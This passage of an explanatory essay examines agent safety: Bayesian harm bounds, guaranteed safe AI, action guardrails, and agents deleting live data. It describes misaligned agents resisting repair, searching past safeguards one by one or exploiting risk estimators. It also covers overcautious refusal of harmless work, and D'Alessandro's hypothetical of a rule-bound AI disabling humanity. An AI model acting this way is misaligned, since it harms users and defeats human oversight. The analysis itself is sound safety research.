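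One argument that misaligned goals are a greater danger than wrong predictions is that an agent that wanted a blackout could resist efforts to restore the power, while a well-intentioned agent that caused one by mistake would help. Another is that greater capability should make honest accidents rarer, but it makes an agent with a bad goal better at pursuing it.

Multiple safeguards also protect better against accidental harm than against deliberate harm. Suppose a disaster happens only if ten safeguards fail, and a careless act has an independent 10% chance of getting past each one. The act then gets past all ten once in ten billion tries. An agent that wants the disaster can look for a way past each safeguard in turn. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on this difference. The argument covers only harms that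 nobody could bring about by chance. For such a harm to occur, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions.

These arguments concern different kinds of disaster. Misaligned goals are the greater danger when a catastrophe takes many steps against people who are trying to prevent it, because honest errors would rarely combine to produce all those steps. But if one widely copied act is enough, the safeguards fail together and good intentions offer no protection. The danger of an accidental catastrophe therefore depends largely on how many systems people build in which a single command can do irreparable damage, and how many of those they connect to agents.

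### Putting a bound on predicted harm

Some researchers want to prove that the chance of harm is below a limit before an agent may act. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider the case where several theories of the world fit the same data and no one knows which is correct. Averaging the theories' forecasts could understate the risk if the correct theory predicts more harm than the others. They instead use the highest forecast of harm from any plausible theory. The true risk can't be higher than that forecast, as long as the correct theory is among the plausible ones.

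To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by their probability given the data, called the posterior. It goes down the list and keeps each theory that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If $I_\alpha$ is the set of theories it keeps, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

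This holds at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the probability the system gave the true theory before seeing any data.

Suppose the shop's agent thinks there is a 96% chance that the folder is a spare copy and a 4% chance that it is live. The average forecast is then a 4% chance of losing the orders. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the method keeps both theories and the bound on that chance is 100%, so the agent leaves the folder alone. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the method drops the theory that the folder is live, and the bound falls to zero.

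Most importantly, the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. If its prior is one in 1,000 and the company wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below one in 20,000. The agent must then heed some very unlikely dangers and will refuse a lot of harmless work. If no theory on the list includes the hourly synchronisation program, the true theory's prior is zero and no value of $\alpha$ is small enough.

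Bengio and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 rounds of a simple game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten options per turn for up to 25 turns, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion that ended the round. With a very low $\alpha$, the method rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a combined risk of about 93%.

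They list several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the posterior with a neural network, how to limit excessive caution, and how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The last problem is another instance of the selection effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of methods, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". Each has a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, overstate the danger. The researchers rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide. The levels range from no world model, to a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited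 or proved consistent with physics. At the highest level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed.

They also show how errors weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a plan that it proves safe for $n$ steps is really safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, this is about 90% for 50 steps but about two in a billion for 10,000 steps. A perfect model of physics would not be enough either, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Such a model would remove effect errors but not state errors.

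Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for people and other complex systems, then proving that the plan is safe for all of them. The shop could assume that the synchronisation program might delete anything it can reach. That would prevent many wrong predictions about other people and systems, but it would also rule out some harmless deletions.

Critics might object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, which are at least explicit in a model. They add that an AI system could carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world that can be modelled well. This last reply applies better to misaligned goals than to accidents, because an agent needs an accurate model to take over a power grid on purpose, while a poor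 model can lead it to black out the grid by accident.

Later work has not closed this gap. The predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues in 2026 estimates the probability of statements about the world, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it looks too harmful. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm with that guardrail in place. But they measure harm by what the available data support, not by what is true, and they exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The result is about hidden goals and does not cover mispredictions like the one that destroyed the shop's orders.

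*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates proven bounds on how often real language models give a harmful answer to a prompt. Its method is especially good at finding lower bounds, which establish a minimum rate of harmful answers. Certifying an agent as safe requires an upper bound that covers the consequences of the agent's actions as well as its text.

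ARIA launched a programme based on these ideas in 2024, directed by Dalrymple, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this, because general models would probably acquire many of the skills needed anyway. Ammann reports that £18 million went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Software is a good place to start because people have written down the rules that a program follows, which nobody can do for a street or an economy.

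### Rules that need less foresight

People can also reduce how much an agent has to predict. The table applies six ways of doing so to the furniture shop.

| Measure | In the furniture shop | What someone must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Action rule | The agent never runs a delete command on the production server | Which server this is, and what else can delete files |
| Narrow permissions | The agent's account cannot change the orders | What the account can really reach |
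| Reversible steps | The agent moves folders to another disk, which erases them after 30 days | Whether anyone will notice a loss within 30 days |
| Trial run | The agent first deletes the folder in an isolated copy of the system | Whether the copy is isolated and behaves like the original |
| Asking first | An engineer approves each deletion | Whether the engineer knows more than the agent |
| Inaction | The agent leaves the disk alone when in doubt | Whether waiting is safe, since a full disk may block new orders |

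An action rule can replace a difficult forecast. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot only has to track the stove, its own position and the time, without predicting a fire. The usual objection is that lists of forbidden acts are incomplete, as PocketOS found when its rule against destructive Git commands did not cover deleting a volume. A company can instead list the permitted commands and forbid everything else. A gap in that list blocks harmless work rather than allowing harm, though a permitted script may still do something unexpected. An action rule also fails if a rule based on a forecast outranks it, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses.

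Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of its beliefs or aims. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had only allowed it to manage web domains, the deletion would have failed whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. However, PocketOS did not realise how much the token allowed, so people can also mispredict what a permission will allow. Some jobs also need dangerous permissions, since an agent can't clear a disk without being able to delete something.

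Reversible steps limit the damage from a wrong prediction. William Baude recovered his lecture notes through Dropbox, and Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Neither safeguard could undo the leak of a customer list or an injury to a pedestrian. Deciding what is reversible also takes some prediction, because an action can destroy the means of undoing it. The September script deleted much of the Git history that the developer would have needed to restore the files.

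In a trial run, an agent observes what an action does instead of predicting it. When Zhao and colleagues ran proposed actions in a sandbox, the Gemini agent's safety adherence was about ten points higher than with forecasts, but two other models gained almost nothing. Test environments can be dangerous if they are not properly separated from live data, as in the September, July and PocketOS losses. A short trial would also miss the synchronisation program, which runs once an hour.

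Asking first brings in someone who may know more. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that can let an action run, block it, or hold it for a cautious intervention when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps. Asking a person is one possible intervention. But an agent that asks only when it is unsure will not ask about a confident mistake. Requiring approval for every deletion would put those mistakes before a person too, but it takes time. If an agent makes 200 deletions a day and each takes an engineer two minutes to review, the reviews take more than six hours. An engineer who has approved 199 harmless deletions may not look closely at the last one, and the name "orders_copy" could mislead a person as easily as an agent.

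Doing nothing often looks like the safest default. Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, found that language-model agents were safer when they could choose to quit in some situations. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared two responses to danger in simulated household tasks. Their monitor learns from past runs how an agent moves between simple states, such as "stove on, robot in the kitchen", and intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls too low. Telling the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved about 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

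Inaction can also cause harm. A robot that freezes outside the kitchen leaves the stove on, and Uber's car in Tempe delayed braking for one second when it had only 1.2 seconds left before the crash. Designers need to choose a safe fallback for each situation. That choice also requires a forecast, but they can make it in advance and test it.

### When rules against harm are unsafe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system could follow respectable moral rules and still be dangerous. Deontological moral theories judge acts more by duties and prohibitions than by overall results. Many of them hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit, and that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

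Philosophers have shown how these principles could require an agent to do as little as possible. Ordinary acts, such as delaying a driver, slightly change when people conceive, and therefore which children are born. Those children will suffer and cause harm, as well as enjoy and create benefits. An agent that acts has helped cause all of this, while one that does nothing merely allows whatever harm occurs. Under such a demanding standard, the benefits of acting are unlikely to outweigh the harms.

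An AI system that reasoned this way might stop working, but D'Alessandro describes worse possibilities. Suppose its rule is to minimise the number of violations it will ever commit, and it expects people to use it to help create vast numbers of new lives. It could decide to disable humanity first. If its rules forbid that, it might still try to persuade people to stop having children. More accurate forecasting would not help, because the argument depends on foreseeing remote consequences that a less capable system would never consider.

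The argument is philosophical, and no AI system has behaved this way. D'Alessandro also accepts, in reply to the part about inaction, that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. The most extreme conclusion follows only if the rule requires the agent to minimise its own future violations. A rule that only limits what the agent does now, such as "do not run the delete command", gives it no reason to disable an engineer who might order a deletion tomorrow.

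Adding an absolute ban on serious harm would not be a simple fix, because a usable ban needs a risk threshold, and a threshold gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. In D'Alessandro's example, an agent is forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, and must be able to tell which is worse. Barrington's method of comparing expected violations would rank the two, but the agent would again have to predict how likely each outcome was.
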